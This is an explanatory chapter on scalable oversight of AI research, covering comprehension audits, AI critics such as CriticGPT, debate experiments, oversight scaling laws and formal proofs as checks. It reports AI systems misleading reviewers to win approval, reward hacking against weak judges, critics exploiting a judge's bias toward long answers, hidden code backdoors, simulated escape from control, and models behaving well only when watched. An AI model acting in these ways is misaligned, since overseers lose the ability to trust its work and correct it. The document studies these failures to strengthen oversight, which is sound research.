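### When the helper gains from approval

A model that helps the reviewer can also mislead her. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) examines a form of amplification in which the model learns to win the approval of a person it also assists. Earlier versions, which also learned to win approval, shape the judgments that train later ones, so misleading help could enter at every level. Some bad ideas would fail as soon as anyone tried them, but if others took years to fail, the method could look much better than it was.

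A model that only predicts the verdict has less incentive to mislead, because training penalises forecasts that are too high as well as those that are too low. But if the same model also helps the reviewer, and is rewarded for accurate forecasts, it could increase its reward by steering her towards the verdict it predicted. Using separate models for the two jobs would remove that incentive. Debate instead rewards an opponent for exposing misleading help.

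A broader objection is that amplification may never produce highly capable AI, because a model that learns to imitate answers does not learn how to keep learning. That matters less for a screen, since developers can build the agents by other methods and use amplification only to improve the verdicts on the agents' work. The reviewer's limited concepts are still a problem, but debate may help. Irving and colleagues describe a dispute over a long proof in a field the judge has never studied. If the debating models narrow the dispute to one logical step, she may be able to check that step without knowing what its terms mean. The researchers were unsure how well people would do this in practice.

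### Asking people to explain what they approve

Help can also leave a reviewer understanding the work less well, if she accepts the model's answers without following them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approval without understanding is meaningless. They propose requiring the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it to independent auditors.

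The auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, study it, and then call a meeting with the team at short notice. The team may use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer questions. Together, its members must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the process they followed, and know the results well. They do not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers often cannot. The auditors also look for evidence that the team understood the work when approving it, so last-minute study should not be enough.

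If the team fails, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the team can show it understands the work. After repeated failures, the team's unit loses its authority to release anything, but individuals face no discipline. Fairly few random audits can detect a widespread problem. If teams could not explain a quarter of their work, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they could not explain 5%, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

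Bodkin and colleagues found signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell by 54% for changes with no detected AI use. For changes with detected AI use, it ended 64% below the early 2024 level. Throughout the period, about 80% of changes without detected AI use still received a human review. Cleaner code could explain part of the drop in comments, so these figures do not measure understanding directly.

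Audits would be especially useful alongside an approval predictor, because an artifact that passes on its score alone may have no reviewer who understands it. But they detect a team's ignorance better than they detect errors that the team and the auditors share. Auditors of the leaking pipeline would ask where each dataset came from and what the deletion step removes. If nobody on the team knew, the pipeline would fail the audit even if no one had discovered the leak. If the team explained the deletion step correctly, but both the team and the auditors believed that exact copies were the only danger, the pipeline would probably pass.

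A developer could also use the results to improve the training data, by giving more weight to verdicts from people who had shown they understood similar work. This is still a proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules need to be refined through real use. They also know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production.

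## Experiments with assisted reviewers

Assisted verdicts can improve the best performance an approval predictor can reach only if the help leads reviewers to real flaws they would otherwise miss. Researchers have tested several kinds of help, mostly on short tasks with known answers. Some of it works, but people who see an AI system's answer often do no better than if they had simply accepted it.

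### Knowing which flaws are real

Counting the flaws that reviewers find requires ground truth that the reviewers don't have. Some researchers plant errors in the work, as in the *BMJ* trial, although planted errors may differ from the ones AI systems make. Others have experts label the work and then test people who lack that expertise. This design is called sandwiching because the AI system's ability lies between that of the two groups. Ground truth can also come from outcomes, such as a program's results on hidden tests or findings made after the review. The experiments described here used hidden tests, and none waited years to see whether research held up.

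Most experiments with assisted reviewers report the average share of flaws that reviewers notice, which is a poor guide to the most flaws a predictor of approval could stop. Suppose a set of work contains 100 flaws. Half are visible, each noticed by 80% of reviewers, and half are hidden, noticed by nobody, so the average is 40%. Help that makes every reviewer notice the visible flaws would raise the average to 50%. So would help that only lets 20% of reviewers notice each hidden flaw. But a perfect predictor that stops work with predicted approval below 90% already stops the visible flaws, so the first kind of help adds nothing. The second kind doubles the number of flaws it stops, because approval of work with hidden flaws falls from 95% to 76%.

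### OpenAI's critic for code

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that people caught about 50% more flaws in summaries when they were shown AI-written critiques.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on code at OpenAI. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug and described it as if they had caught it in review. They could consult a critic model, and tried to write bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that quotes parts of a program and comments on what is wrong with them.

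For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote their own critiques. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, then because they sometimes did not know the relevant libraries, and finally because some bugs were very hard to spot.

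Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer problems than it did, though more than unaided contractors. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred an assisted contractor's critique to an unaided contractor's 60.4% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's critique to an unaided contractor's 62.8% of the time.

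The result most relevant to hidden flaws came from ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one reviewer had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, a person reviewed it again with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the answers reviewed with critiques were only those in which it had reported a problem. But a developer could use a critic in the same way, to choose which approved artifacts to review again.

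In a harder test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, without running either. Critiques did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they had generated many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique of each solution. A developer who picks the best-looking of many designs creates a similar imbalance.

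OpenAI also trained classifiers to tell whether somebody had tampered with a program. On the 10% of programs where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A fast screen that scores only the artifact may therefore miss flaws that a written critique would expose, even if the screen was trained on correct labels.

### Whether models can name the flaw

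A critic is most useful if it can say what is wrong, and *FindTheFlaws* was designed to test this ability with long solutions whose errors experts have marked. Recchia and colleagues obtained the errors in several ways. The medical answers contain mistakes that GPT-4 made by itself, and clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. For the science problems, a model drafted faulty solutions, and experts tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. The programs contain bugs that GPT-4 inserted and then failed to detect when asked.

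The published version of the study tested models up to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both now old. The table shows how often the best model for each kind of material identified the error the experts had marked.

| Material containing the error | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to hard medical questions | 80% | 34% |
| Solutions to advanced science problems | 69% | Not measured |
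| Solutions using theorems from mathematics and science | 87% | Not measured |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that judge a program correctly for a bad reason | 40% | 26% |
| Sentences about law | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences about Lojban, an invented language | 87% | 87% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |

The human figures do not show the best that experts could do. The medical figure, for instance, comes from one clinician per question, and Recchia and colleagues note that several clinicians working together might have done better. A model decided whether each description matched the experts' notes, and it may have favoured certain styles of explanation.

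Both people and models did worst on arguments that reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

A critic can also achieve a high detection rate by objecting too often. In an earlier version of the study, o3-mini marked 96% of the faulty science solutions as flawed but named the actual error in only 62%. It also rejected about 45% of the correct solutions. A predictor trained on verdicts from reviewers who trusted such a critic would learn to reject much sound work.

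### AI help in working review systems

Companies and conferences already give reviewers AI help, but studies of its use mostly measure whether people like it. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers marked 73.8% of an AI tool's comments as resolved. This suggests that the comments were useful, but it doesn't show how many defects the tool or the developers missed. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the company WirelessCar Sweden. Developers generally preferred a tool that gave them a complete review at the start to one that waited for questions, although their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

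The largest trial was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and organisers, who rated the AI reviews above the human ones on several points, including technical accuracy. In a separate test on papers with planted errors, the conference's system caught more of them than an ordinary language model did. It had trouble ranking problems by importance. Neither result measures whether human reviewers found more errors once they had an AI review to read.

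In the study of papers from *Nature* and related journals, one scientist told Kim and colleagues that a paper's human reviewers were very good and that the AI reviewers did better only at checking the code. This is some evidence that reviewers would benefit most from help with that task.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) found that models would be unreliable as the only reviewers. It proposes that a model review every change and that a designated person then decide which ones need human review. Like an approval predictor, this process would save work, but flaws the model misses might never reach a person.

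### When a weaker judge benefits from a critic

To benefit from critiques, a judge must act on accurate ones without rejecting sound work because of wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this with AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution and no critic responded.

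One study used five pairs of strong and weak models. For three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a 0-to-100 scale that gives equal weight to judging right and wrong solutions. Simpler instructions reduced one of these gains to 7 points. For the other two pairs, the critic made no significant difference.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. Adding the critic also made those judges check the solution much less often, because they accepted its opinion as evidence instead of verifying it. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of these two conditions from those of differences in general ability.

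Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before, which is the kind of improvement a screen needs. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit. A developer collecting assisted verdicts may therefore spend its money better on one good critique per artifact than on a full debate.

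### When people defer to the model

People may answer questions more accurately with a model's help than without it, but no more accurately than the model alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons in two studies with questions on law, medicine and Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

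In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, one of which GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly. They gave an initial answer, questioned the model for several minutes and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. They would have scored 75% if they had accepted the model's original answer every time.

Accepting every answer would also have caught none of the model's mistakes, so overall accuracy is not the best measure for a screen. The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants ended with the right answer in 72 of them. Guessing would have produced 96 right answers on average, so the model did more harm than good on those questions. In 40 of the 72, participants had caught the model in a contradiction, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. If a model gave a consistent but false account, questioning it would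 reveal no contradiction.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not reliably improve their overall accuracy, which was 73% compared with 69% for the others. It did make them more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Freelancers with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it and 75% for GPT-4. Experts judged that only about 40% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

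Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. Ten people are too few to show that AI help lowers the scores of the best researchers, but the possibility deserves a larger test.

Doing their own research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who confirmed one detail of the model's argument may have become more confident in its conclusion, even if the error was in another part. A $15 bonus for each correct answer did not remove the effect.

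These results cast doubt on a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which found that people who consulted a model did better than people or the model working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded mostly by answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. That advantage will shrink as models correctly answer more of the questions that people can answer themselves.

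An approval predictor could create the same bias in its own reviewers. If a reviewer sees a predicted approval of 0.95 before she opens the artifact, she has reason to expect it to be sound. A developer should therefore hide the score until the reviewer has recorded her verdict, and could have the critic give the strongest case for and against approval instead of its own conclusion.

### Debates with human judges

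Debate gives the judge arguments on both sides, and recent experiments suggest that it can correct mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, on which many already had strong opinions. Debates between two AI systems raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from a single system lowered it by 1.3%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. Each judge saw a true and a false statement, chose one, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Accuracy did not change significantly when a single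 adviser argued for one answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

These gains do not show that debate is better than asking a good model, because the new experiments did not compare people who used debate with people who consulted a leading model that chose its own answer. The single adviser in the 507-person study had to defend whichever statement the researchers assigned, so its advice was wrong half the time. GPT-5.2, one of the AI judges, was right about 85% of the time before reading any debate, far more often than people were after reading one. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten those who consulted a leading model that chose its own answer.

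AI judges gained less from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Pooling the human judges' answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. A strict predictor relies on minority objections, so developers should record each reviewer's verdict before any discussion.

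Debate has had its clearest successes when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Elasky and colleagues point out that part of the benefit may come from showing the judge the relevant passage instead of helping her reason about it. This limits what we can conclude from the results about hard judgments, but it suggests that debate could help with the leaking pipeline. The reviewers there lack the datasets' records, and a debater with access to them could quote the matching problems.

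### Training against an assisted judge

Most of these experiments tested help on work that no model had learned to make convincing to the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested help while a model was being trained to win the judge's approval. The model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged its solutions and provided the rewards. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

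Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge read a critique before deciding, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and mostly stayed there. The judge's decisions also stayed reliable for much longer. Training on correct answers raised accuracy to 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic.

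The stability is more valuable than the two extra points, because a developer without ground truth cannot tell when to stop training.

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. They think critics will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. No people judged the solutions, and it is unclear what restrictions would stop a critic from misleading human reviewers.

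### Oversight across a gap in ability

Help that works today may fail as the systems under review pull further ahead of their overseers. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly this happens by having language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. They measured the models' general ability with Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven.

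They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which goes on to oversee a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. For example, three steps that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated these chances of success:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
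|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot deliberately harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

The chances fall further when the overseen system is stronger. Even the best result would be far too low for a system that could do serious harm.

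Debate did best partly because stronger models were better judges but no better at winning debates. Recchia and colleagues suggest, less hopefully, that the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers, since the questions did not get harder as the models improved.

Of these experiments, the backdoor game is the closest to reviewing code for hidden flaws. The attacker's program had to pass its original tests but give a wrong result on an input the attacker chose. Stronger models won more often as attackers, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those from weaker models. The programs were short and people could often see the backdoors easily, so the 10% figure is a weak guide to how reviewers would do on large projects.

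### Mistakes that a critic cannot correct

Whether help works may depend on why the reviewer goes wrong. Researchers illustrated this with a simplified version of the game Codenames, in which a model gives a one-word clue that should lead a guesser to certain words and away from forbidden ones. They programmed a careless overseer, which ignored half of the forbidden words, and a biased overseer, which considered them all but underestimated how strongly the clue suggested some of them.

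When a critic pointed out forbidden words, the careless overseer judged 91% of clues correctly, the same share as a faultless one. The biased overseer judged only 72% correctly, because it could still treat a word as harmless after the critic had named it. These results follow from how the researchers programmed the faults, so they illustrate the difference between carelessness and bias but are not evidence about people.

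In technical work, a critic can show a reviewer a reworded test problem that she overlooked, but it cannot so easily correct her judgment on a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. In experiments, debate has changed some mistaken beliefs, but the questions had known answers.

### Claims that still lack a test

None of these experiments shows that assistance lets people find flaws that every expert would otherwise miss in research-level work. The ground truth usually came from experts, planted errors or tests of short programs. Experts cannot label a flaw that none of them recognised, so testing for this would also require old work whose flaws were discovered after it was approved.

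None of them trained an approval predictor on assisted verdicts and checked whether it caught flaws that unaided reviewers miss. McAleese and colleagues said the ideal test of a critic would compare models trained with and without its help, but they considered this test too expensive.

A few results come close. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated particular people's backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. These judges had not learned from the people's verdicts, and their higher accuracy means they did not copy all of the people's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues tried to reproduce good reviewing more directly. They showed GPT-3.5 a conversation from each participant in their first study and told it to imitate that person's way of questioning. Its usual accuracy on the new questions was 75%. No participant's example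 raised it by the ten points needed for a bonus, although one came within a fraction of a point. They also trained GPT-4o on 72 research records from the two best researchers in their second study, but this worked no better than simply asking GPT-4o the question.

These attempts copied how people investigate, whereas a predictor would learn only their verdicts. In a direct test, reviewers would judge the same artifacts with and without help. The developer would train one predictor on each set of verdicts and compare the two on new artifacts with known flaws. The developer would also count separately the flaws that unaided reviewers almost never notice.

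Such a test should also use more than one critic. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic can remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones. If every reviewer relies on the same critic, they could all miss whatever it overlooks, and the predictor would learn the same error.

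## Tests, measured results and proofs as alternatives to approval

Assisted reviewers still give opinions, and an outcome-based check does without them. Anyone can confirm that a chess program has improved by having it play the previous version, without understanding any of its moves. If checks like this covered all technical work, developers could screen work far beyond human ability without predicting approval and without scalable oversight. How much they can cover depends on what a pass guarantees:

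| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The artifact behaved correctly on inputs that somebody chose | All other inputs |
| Result measured in use | The artifact has done well in the conditions it has met so far | Rare, slow or deliberately triggered failures |
| Machine-checked proof | The stated property holds in every case the statement covers | Whether the statement describes what people want |

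### Tests on chosen inputs

Suppose a program gives a wrong answer on one input in 1,000. A developer who runs 1,000 random tests has a 37% chance of seeing no failure, and needs about 3,000 tests to bring that chance below 5%. Random tests are nearly useless against a fault that depends on one particular input, such as a backdoor that responds to a password. The developer can also choose inputs that seem likely to cause failures, but those tests cover only the problems somebody anticipated.

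A test score can mislead even without leaked test problems or cheating. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to a training method, none of which helps, and reports the best result on a test of 150 problems. If the model's true accuracy stays at 40%, each score has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 36% and 44%. If the 100 scores vary independently, the best of them will be about 50% on average, which looks like a 10-point gain. The gain would disappear if the agent ran the winning model once on fresh problems.

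Agents also learn to do whatever passes the test. In the experiment that rewarded a model for passing two simple tests per program, its wrong programs also became better at passing the reviewers' own tests. Hidden tests are harder to exploit, but they become less reliable each time a developer uses them to pick the best design, because the choice favours designs that happen to suit those particular tests.

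### Results measured in use

A developer can release a change to a small share of users and compare their results with everyone else's. This can expose problems that nobody thought to test for, but only after they have affected some users. Rare faults also take many uses to find. If a defect affects one use in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing it.

Faults that ordinary use never triggers can survive for decades. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a 27-year-old flaw the model had found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. These were hidden flaws as defined here, because the code's reviewers had not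 noticed them. Training a predictor on those reviewers' verdicts would not have taught it to rate the code lower.

More recent models have gone further. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model developed. One took over the Chrome browser after a single click, another got past the Android lock screen, and a third ran code on Linux machines without the victim clicking on anything.

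A working attack proves that a flaw is real. A reviewer who cannot follow the model's reasoning can run the attack on a spare machine and see whether it succeeds, so she doesn't need a debate or a prediction of what her colleagues would think. But a model's failure to break a program doesn't prove that the program is secure, because the model may not have searched well enough.

The size of the improvement in finding flaws is less certain than these examples suggest. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence, most of it about Mythos Preview. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, a website of notes on AI research, Epoch AI found a large and real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws. Anthropic had given the model to organisations that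 maintain important software, and the number of reported flaws rose sharply. Spending on the search also rose sharply, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

### The proof about 3-SAT

Proofs give the strongest guarantee because they can cover infinitely many cases at once. The clearest recent example concerns 3-SAT, a problem in logic. The task is to decide whether *n* on-off switches can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying all the settings takes up to 2^*n* attempts. In 1999, the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(*cn*), so faster algorithms could reduce the running time, but it would still grow exponentially with *n*.

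AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. An OpenAI model found one independently. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is:

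2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for any fixed *c* it falls below *cn* once *n* is large enough. Both companies also published proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps small enough for a computer to check. A short program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the accepted axioms and the steps before it. The result doesn't depend on whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof, or on how elegant or confident the writing is. Reviewers' blind spots therefore don't affect this check.

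An approval predictor trained on complexity theorists' past verdicts would probably have given any claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) a very low score. Researchers had relied on the hypothesis for 27 years, and more than 800 papers assumed it or something stronger, according to an Anthropic count cited in *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026). Yet two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow wrote that it was safe to consider the hypothesis false, although he had not checked the proof. His evidence included the Lean proof and simpler versions that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports another simplification a month later.

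Mathematicians often accepted results on trust before they had such tools. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says that nobody can personally verify every result their work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding some of the best-known theorems in his field. This trust is sometimes misplaced. Novaknown reports that László Babai's celebrated algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure stood for 14 months before another mathematician found a serious error. Babai soon repaired it, but an approval predictor trained during those months would have learned that the flawed version was sound.

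### What people still have to read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the theorem written in the file, but it cannot confirm that this theorem is the one people care about. If the definition of 3-SAT accidentally left out all the difficult inputs, a proof that a fast algorithm exists for it could pass every check and be worthless. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that readers also have to examine the axioms and any outside material the proof imports, since an author could slip in the desired conclusion as an assumption.

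OpenAI's proof shows why the exact statement matters. The theorem that Lean checked has a slightly slower running time than the one in OpenAI's paper, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would have assumed it covered the faster time. The difference does not affect the refutation. Ignoring constants and taking logarithms to base 2, the table compares the two exponents as fractions of *n*:

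| Size of *n* | Exponent in the paper | Exponent in the Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(2^20) | 0.020 × *n* | 0.39 × *n* |
| 2^(2^30) | 0.0009 × *n* | 0.027 × *n* |

Both fractions shrink towards zero as *n* grows, so both contradict the hypothesis.

Novaknown also reports that both Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave times for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher working with Claude, pointed out the missing step between the two and in November reported checks that closed this gap for both companies. He added that whether Lean's definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook's is still a matter of interpretation, not proof.

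Reading the formal statement is far easier than reading the proof. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider (2026) confirmed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, without judging the proof, that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker running time. Anthropic kept its statement file short so that people could compare it with the paper.

Formalising a proof can greatly reduce how much a person has to check. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results that one of its models had found and then formalised in Lean. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes, the release lists twelve main statements and the axioms each one uses, so a reader can check those instead of 249 pages. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote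 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. A schoolchild can read the final statement, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2.

A proof also does not establish what a result is good for, which people can judge only if they know why the question was asked. Szeider calculated that on any input that would fit in a computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm tries every possible setting, as the obvious method does. The version with the announced running time starts to behave differently only at 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. The refutation changed what researchers believe about computation, but it would not help an engineer who wanted a faster program.

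### Proofs about ordinary software

Until recently, experts needed years to prove anything substantial about a working program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years.

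According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where a fuzz test passes data to a library. They guarantee that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or the failure of one of its built-in checks. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, and even the longest fuzz test could try only a tiny fraction of them. But the proofs apply to a mathematical model of a processor and operating system. They also do not establish that the program gives the right answer, so an image library that swaps red and blue could pass.

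The missing part is a complete specification, a precise statement of everything the program should and should not do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines how to find logic bugs without one. These bugs break the unwritten rules of how a program should work. For example, a shop's website might let a customer use the same refund code twice. Automated tools rarely detect such bugs because nothing crashes. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. Without a specification, the model has to infer what the developers intended, which requires some of the judgment that a proof was supposed to avoid.

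The leaking pipeline has the same weakness. Its author could prove in Lean that the deletion step removes every practice problem identical to a test problem. The proof would be correct, but the pipeline would still leak. The developer wants no practice problem to ask for the same program as a test problem, whatever the wording, and nobody has a formal definition of that for problems written in English. A reviewer who has never thought about rewording would accept the provable statement, overlooking the same problem in the specification that they would have overlooked in the pipeline.

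### Predicting experimental results

Experiments can test many research claims that have no proof. Running every experiment that agents propose would cost too much, so a developer may want a model to choose among them. The model could learn from the results of past experiments instead of reviewers' opinions. This applies Drexler's distinction between predicting events and predicting approval. The training penalty can stay the same, with *y* now recording the experiment's result.

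In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, now an old model, to read descriptions of two research ideas with the same goal and predict which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained it on about 6,000 pairs from published papers and combined it with a system that looks up related work. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs from papers that appeared after the model's original training data ended.

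On ideas about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. It reached 77% on the full test set, where general models without this training did no better than guessing. On unpublished ideas, including some from AI systems, it was right 63.6% of the time. This is useful evidence that a model can learn things from results that it would not have learned from experts' opinions, although the experts were easy to beat because they did no better than chance.

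An accuracy of 64% or 77% is high enough to help decide which experiment to run first, but too low to justify accepting a finding without running the experiment, because the system would pick the worse idea in roughly a quarter to a third of pairs.

The training data can also contain the errors the model is meant to detect. If papers report inflated scores from contaminated tests, a model trained on those scores will learn to predict inflated ones. Such a model might correctly forecast that the leaking pipeline would reach 52% on the standard test. To forecast that the gain would vanish on fresh problems, it would need examples of similar pipelines tested on fresh problems.

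### Patches that pass their tests

Results can also leave out things that reviewers know. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, AI agents try to fix real problems in open-source projects, and automated tests score each patch. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects whether they would accept the agents' patches.

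In METR's study, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. To account for inconsistency among reviewers, METR also had the maintainers judge human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and adjusted the figure based on how many of those they rejected. Some of the agents' rejected patches broke other code or did not solve the problem. Others worked but did not meet the project's standards for code quality.

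If maintainers object that a patch breaks other code, their objections would help someone write better tests that could catch the fault. But no test at the time can measure how hard a working patch will be to change next year. The maintainers' opinion is the best evidence available on that, and a predictor of that opinion could save them a good deal of reading.

The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their patches after criticism. Current agents might do much better. Even so, a developer who had trusted the tests alone would have overestimated how many of these patches were ready to use.

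### Harms that come late and questions without a measurement

Outcome-based checks help least when the outcome takes too long to appear. Suppose a flaw in a training method takes two years to cause visible harm, and a company builds a new generation of agents every four months. Six generations could inherit the flaw before anyone sees the harm. If the harm is severe enough, there may be no opportunity to learn from it. A model that behaves well only when its inputs suggest people are watching will also produce good measurements until it fails.

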